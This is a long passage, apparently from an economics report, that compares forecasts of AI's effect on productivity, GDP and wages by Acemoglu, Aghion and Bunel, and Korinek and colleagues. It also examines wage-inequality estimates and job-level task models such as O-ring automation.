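Acemoglu's two estimates of the investment response give four figures for GDP after ten years.

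| TFP gain | GDP gain if capital grows in line with output | GDP gain with an investment boom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66% (all exposed tasks alike) | 1.16% | 1.56% |
| 0.53% (hard tasks save less) | 0.93% | 1.40% |

The middle column uses his capital share of 43% for private business. He starts with this case because users of generative AI do not seem to need much equipment of their own. The right-hand column uses estimates of how much capital earlier automation needed. It also assumes that all the investment happens within ten years and that the required return on capital stays the same, so he treats it as an upper limit.

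The investment boom in this calculation is quite small. A 1.56% rise in GDP implies a capital stock about 2% larger than without AI. If capital is worth three and a half years of GDP, that requires extra investment of about 0.7% of GDP a year for ten years, beyond replacing worn-out capital. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists Goldman's 2023 forecast, which has AI investment approaching 1% of US GDP by 2030. The two forecasts therefore differ much less on the amount of investment than on how much it will produce.

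### How the same formula gives 6.8%

Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) uses Acemoglu's formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence. It forecasts a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. The table compares the inputs and, because the four ratios multiply, uses logarithms to split the gap between the forecasts into shares that add up to 100%. The last column shows Acemoglu's forecast if only that row's input changes.

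| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap | Acemoglu's TFP gain with this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% | 2.0% |
| Exposed work on which AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% | 0.7% |

The exposed share accounts for nearly half of the disagreement. The inputs make the forecast large only in combination. In Aghion and Bunel's version, AI saves 12% of all labour costs, equivalent to nearly five hours of a 40-hour week, compared with half an hour in Acemoglu's.

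The 60% figure comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, who scored work by the abilities it requires rather than its tasks. A letting agent's job, for example, depends on reading, writing and speaking, so a score based on abilities can mark the whole job as exposed, although no AI system shows tenants round flats. The two task-based studies that Aghion and Bunel cite, including the one Acemoglu uses, put exposure at 19.9% and 18.5%. Aghion and Bunel also treat a share of tasks as if it were a share of GDP, which is safe only if exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few industries.

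The 50% figure is easier to defend. Aghion and Bunel also object to assuming that costs stay at their 2023 level for ten years, and use a simulation by Svanberg and colleagues in which costs fall 22% a year, the rate at which computing had been getting cheaper. Acemoglu considered that rate but rejected it for his main estimate because cheaper chips don't reduce the cost of programming and data. His reasoning holds for systems that firms build for themselves, but 50% is more plausible than 23% for subscription tools.

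For the saving, Aghion and Bunel average all three early experiments, including Copilot. They use 25% for the customer-service study, which they read as showing a gain of 14% in the first month that settles at 25% or more. The average of 56%, 40% and 25% is 40%. Later trials mostly found smaller savings, so this input looks too high.

Combining the better-supported estimates gives a result between the two forecasts. With Acemoglu's 20% for exposure, Aghion and Bunel's 50% for profitability and the 21% time saving from a later trial inside a company, the TFP gain is 1.1%. With 60% exposure, it is 3.4%. Most of the remaining dispute is about how much work AI can help with.

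Multiplying the inputs also hides the link between exposure and savings. A broader definition of exposure includes tasks that suit AI less well, but Aghion and Bunel apply the same 40% saving to all of them. If AI saved 40% on the first 20% of work and Acemoglu's 7% on the next 40%, the TFP gain would fall from 6.8% to 3.1%, with the other inputs unchanged.

Aghion and Bunel also give a range, from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, by setting every input to its lowest or highest plausible value. They call 0.68 their median estimate, which is close to the midpoint of the range. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, the midpoint leans towards the optimistic end. The geometric mean of the lowest and highest values is about 0.29 points a year.

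Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast without the formula, based on earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points during Europe's electricity boom in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during the US computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. If AI has a similar effect, it will raise annual growth by 0.8 to 1.3 points. The gains from electricity took about thirty years to arrive, because factories first had to give each machine its own motor instead of driving them all from a central shaft. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that the gains from AI are due about now.

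The comparison shows that gains of this size have happened before, but it doesn't establish the disputed claim that AI is comparable to electricity. The date of the gains also depends on the starting point. Counting from the release of ChatGPT would put them in the 2050s.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues worked out three scenarios in September 2026 with a fuller model of the same type. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company that makes Claude. They split the formula's inputs slightly differently, into the share of tasks AI affects, the share of work on those tasks that people do with AI by 2030, and the fall in cost where they use it. Labour's share of income starts at 60%.

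| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Work on those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost where people use AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP gain by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP gain by 2030 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast, with AI used on 4% of tasks instead of 4.6% and a similar saving, but the gain arrives in six years instead of ten. The MIT Stone Center converts the totals into yearly rates of 0.12 percentage points for the modest scenario, 0.51 for the substantial one and 2.10 for the extreme one. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 therefore lies between the substantial and extreme scenarios. The center also offers an online calculator for trying different inputs.

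The TFP gain in the extreme scenario is about 19 times that in the modest one, although none of the inputs is more than three times as large. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares the modest scenario to the internet, whose effect was hard to see in national statistics. The substantial scenario has a greater impact than the internet or the railways, and the extreme one probably requires AI systems that improve themselves.

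Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not call them predictions. They describe the modest scenario as close to Acemoglu's forecast and to estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The substantial one resembles the forecasts of Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and Aghion and Bunel, and the extreme one belongs with studies of AI that can do nearly all human work. The scenarios therefore show what each forecaster has to believe, but they add no evidence about which forecast is right.

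The paper also includes a survey of 10,980 US adults, who said when they expected AI to be able to do each of eight mental tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would save. Putting their median answers into the model gives roughly the substantial scenario. The survey measures public expectations, and most respondents have no special knowledge of how fast firms adopt technology.

Korinek and colleagues find that the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so data up to late 2026 can do little to distinguish them. They note that the small effects so far are consistent with both a modest future and the early stage of an extreme one.

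### Science, existing machines and new tasks

The most common objection to Acemoglu's forecast is that it leaves out the ways AI could matter most. In a published discussion of the paper, David Hémous (2025) raises questions about how AI will affect innovation and the tasks that machines already do.

Acemoglu's case for leaving out improvements to existing machines is the weakest. He bases it on what generative AI does, but his forecast covers all kinds of AI. His examples of improving existing automation include stock control and quality checks, where computer vision is useful. His evidence about which occupations are highly exposed to AI does not measure whether AI makes existing robots better.

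Capital earns 43% of private business income in Acemoglu's figures. Under Hulten's formula, if AI made capital just 1.5% more productive in the tasks it already does, TFP would rise by about 0.65%, as much as all the effects in his forecast combined. Much of that capital is buildings and vehicles that AI may hardly improve, so the actual gain could be far smaller. But because capital's share of income is so large, even a small improvement would change the result.

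Korinek and colleagues leave out the same channel, although they call it potentially important for growth and for sustaining the labour share. Their extreme scenario is therefore not an upper limit either. Electrification worked through this channel, because the factories that replaced their drive shafts with electric motors already had machines.

Aghion and Bunel also leave AI's effect on science out of their 6.8% estimate because they cannot put a number on it, and they say this makes the estimate a lower bound in one respect. They compare AI to calculus, which transformed physics, and to polished lenses, which revealed microorganisms. They think AI that helps produce ideas would raise the growth rate permanently, whereas the gains from automating ordinary work stop once every firm has adopted AI.

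Korinek and colleagues disagree that the effect on growth is permanent. In their model, a one-time increase in research effort makes the economy richer in the long run but does not permanently raise its growth rate, because new ideas get harder to find. Ideas also accumulate slowly, and research still needs physical work such as experiments, so they expect little from this channel by 2030.

A gain of under 1% is small compared with the extreme scenario's 32% rise in GDP, but not compared with Acemoglu's forecast of about 1%. If faster research added only 0.3% to output per worker over the decade, his forecast would rise by nearly a third. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof already makes his judgement about science look too cautious for mathematics, but most of the effect on GDP has to come through products, which take longer. Aghion and Bunel describe AI that suggests millions of possible new materials,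 each of which somebody still has to make and test.

The formula cannot include new tasks because it measures savings on existing spending. Acemoglu gives three reasons for leaving them out. First, they are hard to measure, and the exposure scores do not cover them. Second, technology companies were concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data. Third, useful new tasks may need new institutions and regulations before they appear.

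The useful new tasks Acemoglu has in mind would give skilled workers better information. An electrician facing a fault in unfamiliar equipment could get reliable advice and take on repairs that now need a specialist. A teacher could find out which pupils are stuck on which part of a topic and plan lessons for each group. He doubts that general chatbots are the right tool, because the advice has to be reliable and fit the situation.

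Acemoglu's reasons support caution about the size of the gain from new kinds of work, but not setting it at zero. If 60% of today's workers are in occupations created since 1940, as Goldman's economists noted, then at a steady pace about a tenth of the workforce moves into new kinds of work every decade, more than twice the 4.6% of GDP in Acemoglu's forecast. No single technology accounts for all of this shift, and the figure does not show how much more productive the new work is. Still, it suggests that the omitted gain could be as large as the forecast itself.

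### Competition among AI suppliers

In his comments on *The simple macroeconomics of transformative AI* (2024), Benoît Cœuré, speaking as an official of the French competition authority, accepts Acemoglu's framework and argues that weak competition could make the gains even smaller. A few large technology companies already control much of the data, computing power and money that advanced models need, and they could make it expensive for customers to switch to a rival.

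Suppose an AI tool saves the lettings agency £1.40 on an advertisement and costs almost nothing to run. If the supplier charges £1.20, the agency keeps only 20p and may decide that the tool isn't worth the trouble. If it doesn't buy the tool, the economy misses out on the whole £1.40. If it does, the economy gains £1.40, but most of it goes to the supplier. Market power therefore lowers the productivity forecast mainly by slowing adoption.

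Cœuré is more hopeful about the firms that turn models into services for particular industries. Running a model costs far less than training one, and a service for hospitals needs different data from a service for manufacturers, so there is room for many suppliers.

Aghion and Bunel share the concern and point to the computer boom. Firms such as Google and Amazon first helped raise productivity growth, but then became so dominant that they discouraged new rivals, and growth slowed. With AI, the dominant firms are in place from the start. Neither Cœuré nor Aghion and Bunel estimate how much this would reduce growth.

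### New tasks that do harm

Some new tasks raise GDP but make people worse off. Acemoglu calls these "bad" new tasks, and his examples include deepfakes, manipulative advertising, addictive social media and cyberattacks. He calculates the change in welfare as the extra output minus the harm it does, so welfare falls when a new task does more than a dollar of harm for each dollar of output it adds.

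His evidence comes from an experiment in which Bursztyn and colleagues asked US college students what social media was worth to them. On average, the students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month while others kept using it, and $47 to give up Instagram. But they would have paid $28 a month to have everyone they knew, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 a month for the same on Instagram. The students want to be on these platforms because others are, but most would prefer that nobody used them.

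Averaged over the two platforms, a user would pay $53 to stay and $19 for everyone to leave. If the companies could collect the whole $53, each dollar of revenue would come with a net welfare loss of 36 cents. To estimate how much revenue such activities could bring in, Acemoglu adds up the revenue of Meta, Alphabet, Snapchat, TikTok and X, which is about $460 billion, or 1.64% of US GDP. Spending on computer security and an allowance for what attackers spend bring the total to about 2%. Multiplying 2% by 0.36 gives a welfare loss of 0.72%, which the paper misprints as 0.072% in one place.

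Measured GDP would therefore rise by 2% while welfare fell by the equivalent of 0.72%. The welfare loss would be about as large as the TFP gain Acemoglu expects from AI, although he does not subtract it from his forecast.

The evidence for this number is very thin, and Acemoglu calls the attempt speculative. The experiment measured students' views of two apps, but he also applies the result to search advertising and computer security. The $460 billion is what companies already earn, not what AI would add. The figures for Meta and Alphabet are worldwide revenue, but he compares them with US GDP alone. Leaving out Alphabet, whose search advertisements he admits may not be manipulative, cuts the 2% to about 0.9% and the welfare loss to about 0.3%.

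Some of his choices understate the loss. He ignores people who don't use the platforms, and including them raises the amount people would pay to shut the platforms down from $19 to $30. Companies also actually collect less than $53 per user, so the harm per dollar they collect is greater.

The example shows convincingly that GDP can rise while welfare falls, but because Acemoglu quantifies only the harmful new tasks, it does not show that they will outweigh the useful ones.

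### What Acemoglu said in 2026

Two years after the paper, Acemoglu had hardly changed his forecast. *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported an April speech in Toronto in which he rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation was a few years away. In May, *MIT Technology Review* published *Three things in AI to watch, according to a Nobel-winning economist* (2026), and Digital Today reported that he told the magazine his view had not changed much. In *Nobel prize winning economist remains skeptical that AI will replace human workers*, CuencaHighLife's reprint of a *Technology Review* article, he expected conflicting evidence for some time and stressed how uncertain the outlook is. He was watching for AI applications that ordinary workers find easy to use, which he thought were still missing.

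In the June *Fortune* article *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported Acemoglu's estimate that TFP would rise by about 0.55% over the decade, with AI profitably automating about 5% of tasks and GDP rising by 1% or 1.5%. The 0.55% comes from the April 2024 draft, and the published paper revised it to 0.53%.

In an essay published in July (Chinese translation by Huxiu, 2026), Acemoglu explains why he expects AI to have a slow effect. The dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking recognised 95% of words correctly in 1997, but consumers got little from the technology for the next twenty years because of company takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems. The comparison is a fair warning that a capable technology can fail to become a useful product. It applies less well to chatbots, since ChatGPT reached an estimated 100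 million users in two months, though firms still have to integrate chatbots into their work.

The essay predicts that AI will be able to fully replace people in less than 5% of work within ten years. The paper's 4.6% also includes work in which AI only helps people. If AI fully replaces people in nearly 5% of work and also speeds up other work, the productivity gain should be larger than the paper estimates.

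Acemoglu accepts that the technology has improved. He told the *Washington Post*, as quoted by MIT News, that there was "an acceleration" at the end of 2025 and the beginning of 2026, and that AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, had become much better at coding and other simple mental tasks. Better agents should raise the share of work where AI is profitable, the cost savings on that work, or both. An unchanged forecast then makes sense only if slow adoption, rather than the models' ability, limits the gain in the next few years.

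He also told Lichtenberg that really large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do essentially all the work people can). His own numbers support this. Goldman's forecast of 1.5 points a year corresponds to a TFP gain of about 9% over ten years. Even if firms used AI for all of the exposed 20% of work, it would have to save about 85% of the labour to reach that. With Aghion and Bunel's exposed share of 60%, a saving of about 28% would be enough. Whether a boom needs AGI therefore depends mostly on the exposed share, and Acemoglu's figure for that comes from ratings GPT-4 produced in 2023.

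## Estimates of who gains and who loses

A forecast of total factor productivity doesn't show whose pay will rise, and neither does the basic task model, because everyone in it earns the same wage per unit of effective labour. To forecast inequality, Acemoglu divides American workers into 500 groups and applies a method that he and Pascual Restrepo developed to explain how earlier automation changed pay. He finds no evidence that AI will reduce inequality in labour income, but he expects AI to increase it less than earlier automation did.

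### What automation did to wages after 1980

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* and its supplement, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) studied 500 demographic groups, one of which might be US-born white men in mid-career who finished high school but not college. They compared the change in each group's pay between 1980 and 2016 with the share of its tasks that machines had taken over.

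Nobody recorded that share, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated it from the industries and jobs in which each group worked:

$$\text{Task displacement}_g = \sum_i \omega_g^i\cdot\frac{\omega_{gi}^R}{\omega_i^R}\cdot\left(-d\ln s_i^{L,\text{auto}}\right)$$

Here $\omega_g^i$ is the share of group $g$'s pay that comes from industry $i$. The fraction is the share of the group's pay in that industry that comes from routine jobs, divided by the same share for all the industry's workers. The last term is the percentage fall in the industry's labour share, or the part of that fall that automation caused. Automation always lowers the labour share in the task model, so a fall is a sign that machines have taken over tasks. The formula assumes that machines took those tasks from routine jobs.

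Suppose a group of men without degrees earns 40% of its pay in car factories, where automation cut the labour share by 30%, and the rest in restaurants, where it cut the share by 2%. The men rely on routine jobs twice as much as the average worker in the factories, and as much as the average worker in restaurants. Their task displacement is 0.4 × 2 × 30% plus 0.6 × 1 × 2%, or about 25%. Graduates with the same mix of industries who rely on routine jobs half as much as the average worker in both industries would have a displacement of about 7%.

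Wages grew much more slowly for groups with more displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute between 50% and 70% of the changes in the US wage structure to the relative losses of groups that did routine work in rapidly automating industries. They separately measured how concentrated each group was in industries with falling labour shares and in routine jobs, to check that the combination mattered. The link between displacement and wage growth also held when they accounted for weaker unions and firms' growing power over prices.

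Later estimates by Acemoglu and colleagues add the effect on employment. A group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation worked 8.2% fewer hours per person, and its relative wage fell 12%. Together these reduced the group's relative earnings per person by about 19%. Shifts of spending between industries and changes in firms' profit margins had much smaller effects.

These estimates compare groups with one another, so they don't capture a change in everyone's pay or losses that spread from one group to another.

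### How losses spread between groups

When software replaces clerks, some look for work in shops, which lowers shop workers' pay even though no machine has taken over any of their tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these knock-on changes ripple effects and summarise them in a table of numbers called the propagation matrix.

Suppose clerks and shop workers are groups of equal size, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and software takes over 4% of clerks' tasks. Ignoring any gain in output, this directly cuts clerks' wages by 8%, which is the 4% loss of tasks divided by 0.5. Clerks are now cheaper to employ, so firms give them some of the shop workers' tasks. Suppose that for every 1% fall in clerks' relative wage, tasks equal to 0.25% of each group's work move from shop workers to clerks.

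The moves stop when clerks' wages are down by 6% and shop workers' by 2%. At that point the gap of four percentage points has moved 1% of tasks, leaving clerks with a net loss of 3% of their tasks and shop workers with a loss of 1%. Doubling those figures gives the wage changes. In matrix form,

$$\begin{pmatrix}-6\%\\-2\%\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-8\%\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

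Each row shows what share of a group's own shock, and of every other group's shock, passes through to its wage. Ripple effects shift a quarter of the clerks' loss to workers the software did not directly affect, but the average loss is still 4%.

With 500 groups, the spillover matrix has 250,000 entries, far more than can be estimated from 500 wage changes. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore assume that similar groups, such as those working in the same occupations, compete more closely. In their 2024 paper on wage premiums, they account for both these spillovers and the productivity gain, and estimate that automation caused 52% of the rise in inequality between groups since 1980.

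### The forecast for AI

Acemoglu applies the same matrix to AI. The forecast change in group $g$'s wage is

$$d\ln w_g = Q_g\cdot\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}\,d\ln y+\frac{1}{\sigma}\,d\ln f-\frac{1}{\sigma}\,d\ln\Gamma^{\text{auto}}\right)$$

where $Q_g$ is the group's row in the propagation matrix. The rise in GDP, $d\ln y$, lifts all wages. The term $d\ln f$ covers shifts of spending between industries as some products get cheaper, and $d\ln\Gamma^{\text{auto}}$ lists the share of tasks that each of the 500 groups loses.

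Acemoglu cannot measure a past fall in the labour share for AI, so he uses the exposure ratings instead. If 5% of a group's pay comes from fully exposed occupations, he counts the group as losing 5% of its tasks. He spreads the effects over 49 industries and assumes that consumers switch very little between industries' products when prices change (an elasticity of 0.2).

Exposure to AI is spread much more evenly across workers than exposure to robots, specialised machinery and earlier software. People without a high school diploma have the lowest exposure, followed by those with postgraduate degrees. Exposure is highest among people with a college degree, some college or a two-year associate degree. AI affects the middle of the education range somewhat more than either end, whereas earlier automation took work mainly from people without degrees.

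The average wage rises by about 1% over ten years. For someone earning $60,000 a year, that is about $600 more a year by the end of the decade. Workers without a high school diploma gain slightly more, about 1.3%, and the wage gap between people with postgraduate degrees and both high school and college graduates widens slightly.

Acemoglu expects wages to fall slightly for some women with less education, a loss that does not show up in the averages for education groups. A likely reason is that women without degrees lose tasks at a higher rate than men with similar schooling. Many of these women do office and administrative work, which is rated as highly exposed to AI, while many of the men work in construction, transport or repairs.

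Acemoglu measures inequality between groups by the standard deviation of log wages, which rises from 0.35 to 0.36. A group one standard deviation above the average earns about 42% more than the average at the start and about 43% more at the end. Because both figures are rounded, the actual rise could be 0.002 or almost ten times that. The forecast is therefore for hardly any change in inequality between groups, and it gives little reason to expect a rise rather than a fall.

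The forecast of who will be affected has firmer support than the forecast of how large the effects will be. It depends on how occupations rank by exposure, and different rating methods agree much more on that ranking than on the level of exposure.

### From a loss of 6% to a gain of 1%

The published figures imply a large loss for the average worker before ripple effects. Exposure averages 4.62% and GDP rises by 1.56%, so with σ at 0.5, and leaving out shifts between industries, the direct effect is

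$$2\times(1.56\%-4.62\%)=-6.1\%$$

Yet the average wage in the forecast rises by about 1%. Acemoglu says the full estimates add shifts between industries and ripple effects to the direct effect. Neither looks able to turn a loss of this size into a gain. Ripple effects spread a loss across groups of workers, as they did between clerks and shop workers. Lower wages may also persuade firms to keep some tasks with people, which makes the loss smaller but can't reverse it. Shifts in spending between industries raise demand for some workers and reduce it for others.

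When the return on capital is fixed, the wage rise equals the TFP gain divided by the labour share. At a labour share of 57%, this gives 1.2% for the TFP forecast of 0.66% and 0.9% for the lower forecast of 0.53%. The average wage gain of about 1% is therefore consistent with the rest of the model, but the displacement of 4.62% is hard to reconcile with the small rise in GDP.

The table uses the model's equations with a TFP gain of 0.53%, a labour share of 57% and a fixed return on capital. In one case, workers lose all the exposed tasks that are profitable to do with AI. In the other, they lose only the hours AI saves on those tasks, which is about 22% of the work in them, or 1% of all work.

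| After ten years | Workers lose all 4.62% | Workers lose only the hours saved | Acemoglu's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage | +0.9% | +0.9% | About +1% |
| GDP | +5.1% | +1.5% | +1.4% |
| Capital share | +2.4 points | +0.3 points | +0.31 points |

Counting only the hours saved as lost tasks fits the published results closely. It also makes economic sense, because an agent who writes an advertisement 27% faster with AI has kept most of the task. The fit is looser for the version that treats easy and hard tasks alike, where the GDP gain is 1.8% compared with Acemoglu's 1.56%. But Acemoglu describes all of a group's exposure as lost tasks, and he does not explain in his discussion of the results how a direct loss of 6% becomes a gain of 1%.

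How completely AI takes over workers' tasks matters most for the split between capital and labour. If AI took over 4.62% of those tasks completely, capital's share of income would rise more than seven times as much as Acemoglu forecasts, but the average wage would still rise by 0.9%, as he forecasts.

### How helping low-paid workers can widen the gap

Acemoglu shows that AI can widen pay gaps even when it makes low-skill workers more productive in some of their tasks, if it doesn't create new tasks for them. So although the customer-service assistant helped weaker agents most, AI may not narrow pay gaps.

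Consider an economy with 110 workers, no machines and ten equally important tasks. Sixty less-skilled workers do five of the tasks, 50 skilled workers do the other five, and neither group can do the other's work. In the task model, the ratio of the less-skilled wage to the skilled wage is

$$\frac{w_L}{w_H}=\left(\frac{\Gamma_L}{\Gamma_H}\cdot\frac{H}{L}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}$$

where $L$ and $H$ are the numbers of less-skilled and skilled workers. $\Gamma_L$ adds up the less-skilled workers' tasks, counting each one as their productivity in it raised to the power σ − 1, and $\Gamma_H$ does the same for skilled workers. If productivity is 1 everywhere, both sums are 5. With σ at 0.5, the ratio is (50/60)², or 69%. Suppose that means £20 an hour for less-skilled workers and £28.80 for skilled ones.

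AI then doubles less-skilled workers' productivity in two of their five tasks. Because σ − 1 is −0.5, each of those tasks now counts as 0.71 instead of 1, and $\Gamma_L$ falls from 5 to 4.41. The relative wage falls to 54%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Less-skilled wage | £20.00 | £19.26 |
| Skilled wage | £28.80 | £35.58 |
| Total output (before = 100) | 100 | 111 |

The economy is 11% richer, but the workers who became more productive earn 4% less. Customers want only a little more of the two improved tasks, so the number of people doing them falls from 24 to about 19. The other five or so move to the remaining three less-skilled tasks, where the extra supply lowers prices. Skilled work hasn't become easier to produce, so its price rises.

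The result depends on σ. If σ were 1, relative pay would not change, and if it were 2, the less-skilled wage would rise by 18% relative to the skilled wage. At Acemoglu's value of 0.5, even a 10% productivity gain in the same two tasks lowers the less-skilled wage by 0.4% and raises the skilled wage by 3.4%.

The effect on inequality also depends on what AI allows people to do. If AI lets less-skilled workers take over a tenth of the skilled workers' tasks and do them equally well, instead of speeding up their existing work, the two sums become 5.5 and 4.5 and the wage gap disappears. A tool that helps receptionists answer more calls can therefore have the opposite effect on inequality from one that lets them do part of a solicitor's job, though an experiment might record both as large gains for the less skilled.

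The example is consistent with the customer-service study, which compared people doing the same task. Suppose one agent solves two problems an hour, another solves three, and the firm pays for each problem solved. If AI raises the weaker agent's output by 30% and leaves the other's unchanged, the stronger agent's lead in pay shrinks from 50% to about 15%, whatever happens to the price per problem. Pay can therefore become more equal among customer-service agents even if it falls relative to pay in other occupations.

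### Capital and labour income

In the forecast with an investment boom, GDP rises by between 1.4% and 1.56% and the average wage by about 1%, so a larger share of national income goes to the owners of capital. Acemoglu estimates that the capital share rises by about 0.31 percentage points, or some $87 billion a year based on the GDP figure of about $28 trillion he uses elsewhere in the paper. Workers as a whole still earn more than they would without AI.

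In this version of the forecast, the capital share rises because firms use more machines and software, while the return on capital doesn't change.

The wage gain is much less secure than the small rise in the capital share suggests. With a capital share of 43%, a 1% rise in the return on capital lowers the average wage by about 0.75% if the TFP gain stays the same. A TFP gain of 0.53% would then leave the average wage unchanged if the return rose by about 1.2%, for example from 8% a year to 8.1%. Any larger rise would lower the average wage.

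Acemoglu's GDP figure is an upper limit because he assumes that the return on capital stays fixed and that investment is completed within ten years. These assumptions also raise his forecast for the average wage, which gains most when capital is plentiful and cheap. His forecast of a 1% wage gain is therefore close to the largest that his TFP figure allows.

Acemoglu's forecast compares what the 500 groups earn from work. It doesn't assign capital income to anyone, so it doesn't measure inequality between households. Richer households own most capital, so a larger capital share of income would probably widen the gap in total income, even if wages stayed as equal as he predicts.

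### Using past automation to predict AI

Acemoglu acknowledges that ripple effects may depend on the technology, but he thinks they can't be estimated in advance for generative AI. The existing matrix describes a period when displaced workers came mostly from factories and offices and had no degree. Workers with degrees may move between jobs differently. An accountant can apply for a bookkeeper's job far more easily than a bookkeeper can become an accountant, so losses among graduates could spread to workers without degrees more than in the old estimates.

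Suppose the clerks in the two-group example are graduates and the shop workers have no degree. If the entries that link the two groups were 0.4 instead of 0.25, an 8% direct loss for the clerks would become a fall of 4.8% for them and 3.2% for the shop workers. Inequality between the groups would change less, but the shop workers, whom AI never displaced, would bear much more of the loss. This may matter for less-educated workers, whose forecast gain of 1.3% depends on low exposure to AI and on limited competition from more-educated workers.

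The difference in timing has the opposite effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied changes over 36 years, long enough for many displaced workers to retire and for young people to choose different careers. The AI forecast covers ten years, which gives people less time to retrain or move, so the losses are likely to stay more concentrated in the groups that AI affects directly. The old matrix would then make the effects of AI look more evenly spread than they will be within the decade.

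The wage forecast also simplifies by treating all exposure to AI as automation. The 27% saving comes from experiments in which people kept their tasks and did them faster with AI, but the forecast counts these gains as the removal of tasks. Acemoglu argues that the results would be broadly similar if task complementarity and automation affected the groups within each occupation in the same proportions. They could differ if some groups benefited more from assistance, and he suggests that workers with moderate expertise might. He cannot separate complementarity from automation in his data.

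Counting assistance as automation probably makes the predicted wage changes too large, and is more likely to exaggerate the differences between groups than to hide them. Acemoglu and colleagues find that tools which improve workers' output in their existing tasks have fairly small effects on wages and inequality, while automation can have large ones. Separating the two would not necessarily turn the losses of less-educated women into gains, since a tool that speeds up existing work can also lower its users' wages.

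The forecast also leaves out differences between people in the same group. Two women with the same education, age, ethnicity and country of birth may have very different skills and pay, and such differences account for a large part of wage inequality in the United States. The best experimental evidence on AI and inequality concerns these differences, since some of the customer-service agents who gained most and least would fall into the same demographic group.

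Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) found that earlier automation reduced wage differences within groups by removing wage premiums. If AI did the same, total wage inequality could fall because some workers lost their premiums, even if the gap between groups matched Acemoglu's prediction. AI that raised the output of novices would instead reduce differences within groups by raising the pay of the lowest earners.

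## Models in which the tasks of a job depend on one another

In Acemoglu's model, a firm assigns each task to labour or capital, whichever does it more cheaply, regardless of how it assigns the other tasks. Because the model does not group tasks into jobs, it does not distinguish between a letting agent who loses one of five duties and a copywriter who loses their only duty.

Autor (2026) points out in the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that the distinction between tasks and jobs does not matter when there is only one type of labour, as in the basic version of Acemoglu's model. It matters when groups of workers have different strengths, and matters more when firms bundle tasks into jobs, because the same task then plays different roles in different occupations.

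In 2026 several economists published job-level models, in which something ties the tasks of a job together.

### When every task has to go well

The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model (1993) describes work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole product. For example, a tenancy contract with the right rent but the wrong tenant's name is worth very little. Kremer named the model after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a single worker's job.

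The job has $n$ tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities:

$$Y=q_1\times q_2\times\cdots\times q_n$$

A worker has $h$ hours to divide among $n$ tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds $a$ to its quality. The worker does best by dividing the hours equally, which gives every task quality $ah/n$. The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality $\theta$, which leaves the worker more time for the other tasks.

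Suppose output is the product of the quality of two tasks. A worker who splits the day between them does each at quality 0.5, so output is 0.25. If a machine of quality 0.4 takes over one task, the worker can spend the whole day on the other and do it at quality 1. Output rises to 0.4, even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did. A firm that compared the machine and the worker on that task alone might have kept the worker on it.

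*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, works through the general case. If machines take over $k$ of the $n$ tasks, output rises when

$$\theta^k\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}>\left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^n$$

In a job with ten tasks, a machine that takes over one of them raises output if its quality is more than about 39% of the worker's. If machines take over nine tasks, their quality must be more than about 77% of the worker's to raise output, because the nine lower-quality results multiply together.

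The gain depends on the worker being able to use the freed time. According to *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), most models assume that workers can shift effort between the tasks of a job without loss. If the worker in the example can't shift effort, quality in the remaining task stays at 0.5 and output falls from 0.25 to 0.2. A letting agent who saves an hour on advertisements may not be able to spend it on viewings, because tenants can only view flats when they are free.

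### Learning one task by doing another

Tasks may also depend on each other because doing one teaches a worker how to do the next. In *Workflows and Automation*, Philip Trammell shows that automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or nothing to output. Workers keep doing some of the tasks a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at the tasks it can't do.

Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes Trammell's example of debugging. Suppose a programmer spends four hours writing some code and four hours debugging it. If AI writes the code, but the programmer is half as fast at debugging code they didn't write, the debugging takes eight hours and no time is saved. If AI can later debug the code too, all eight hours are saved, so the whole gain comes from automating the second task.

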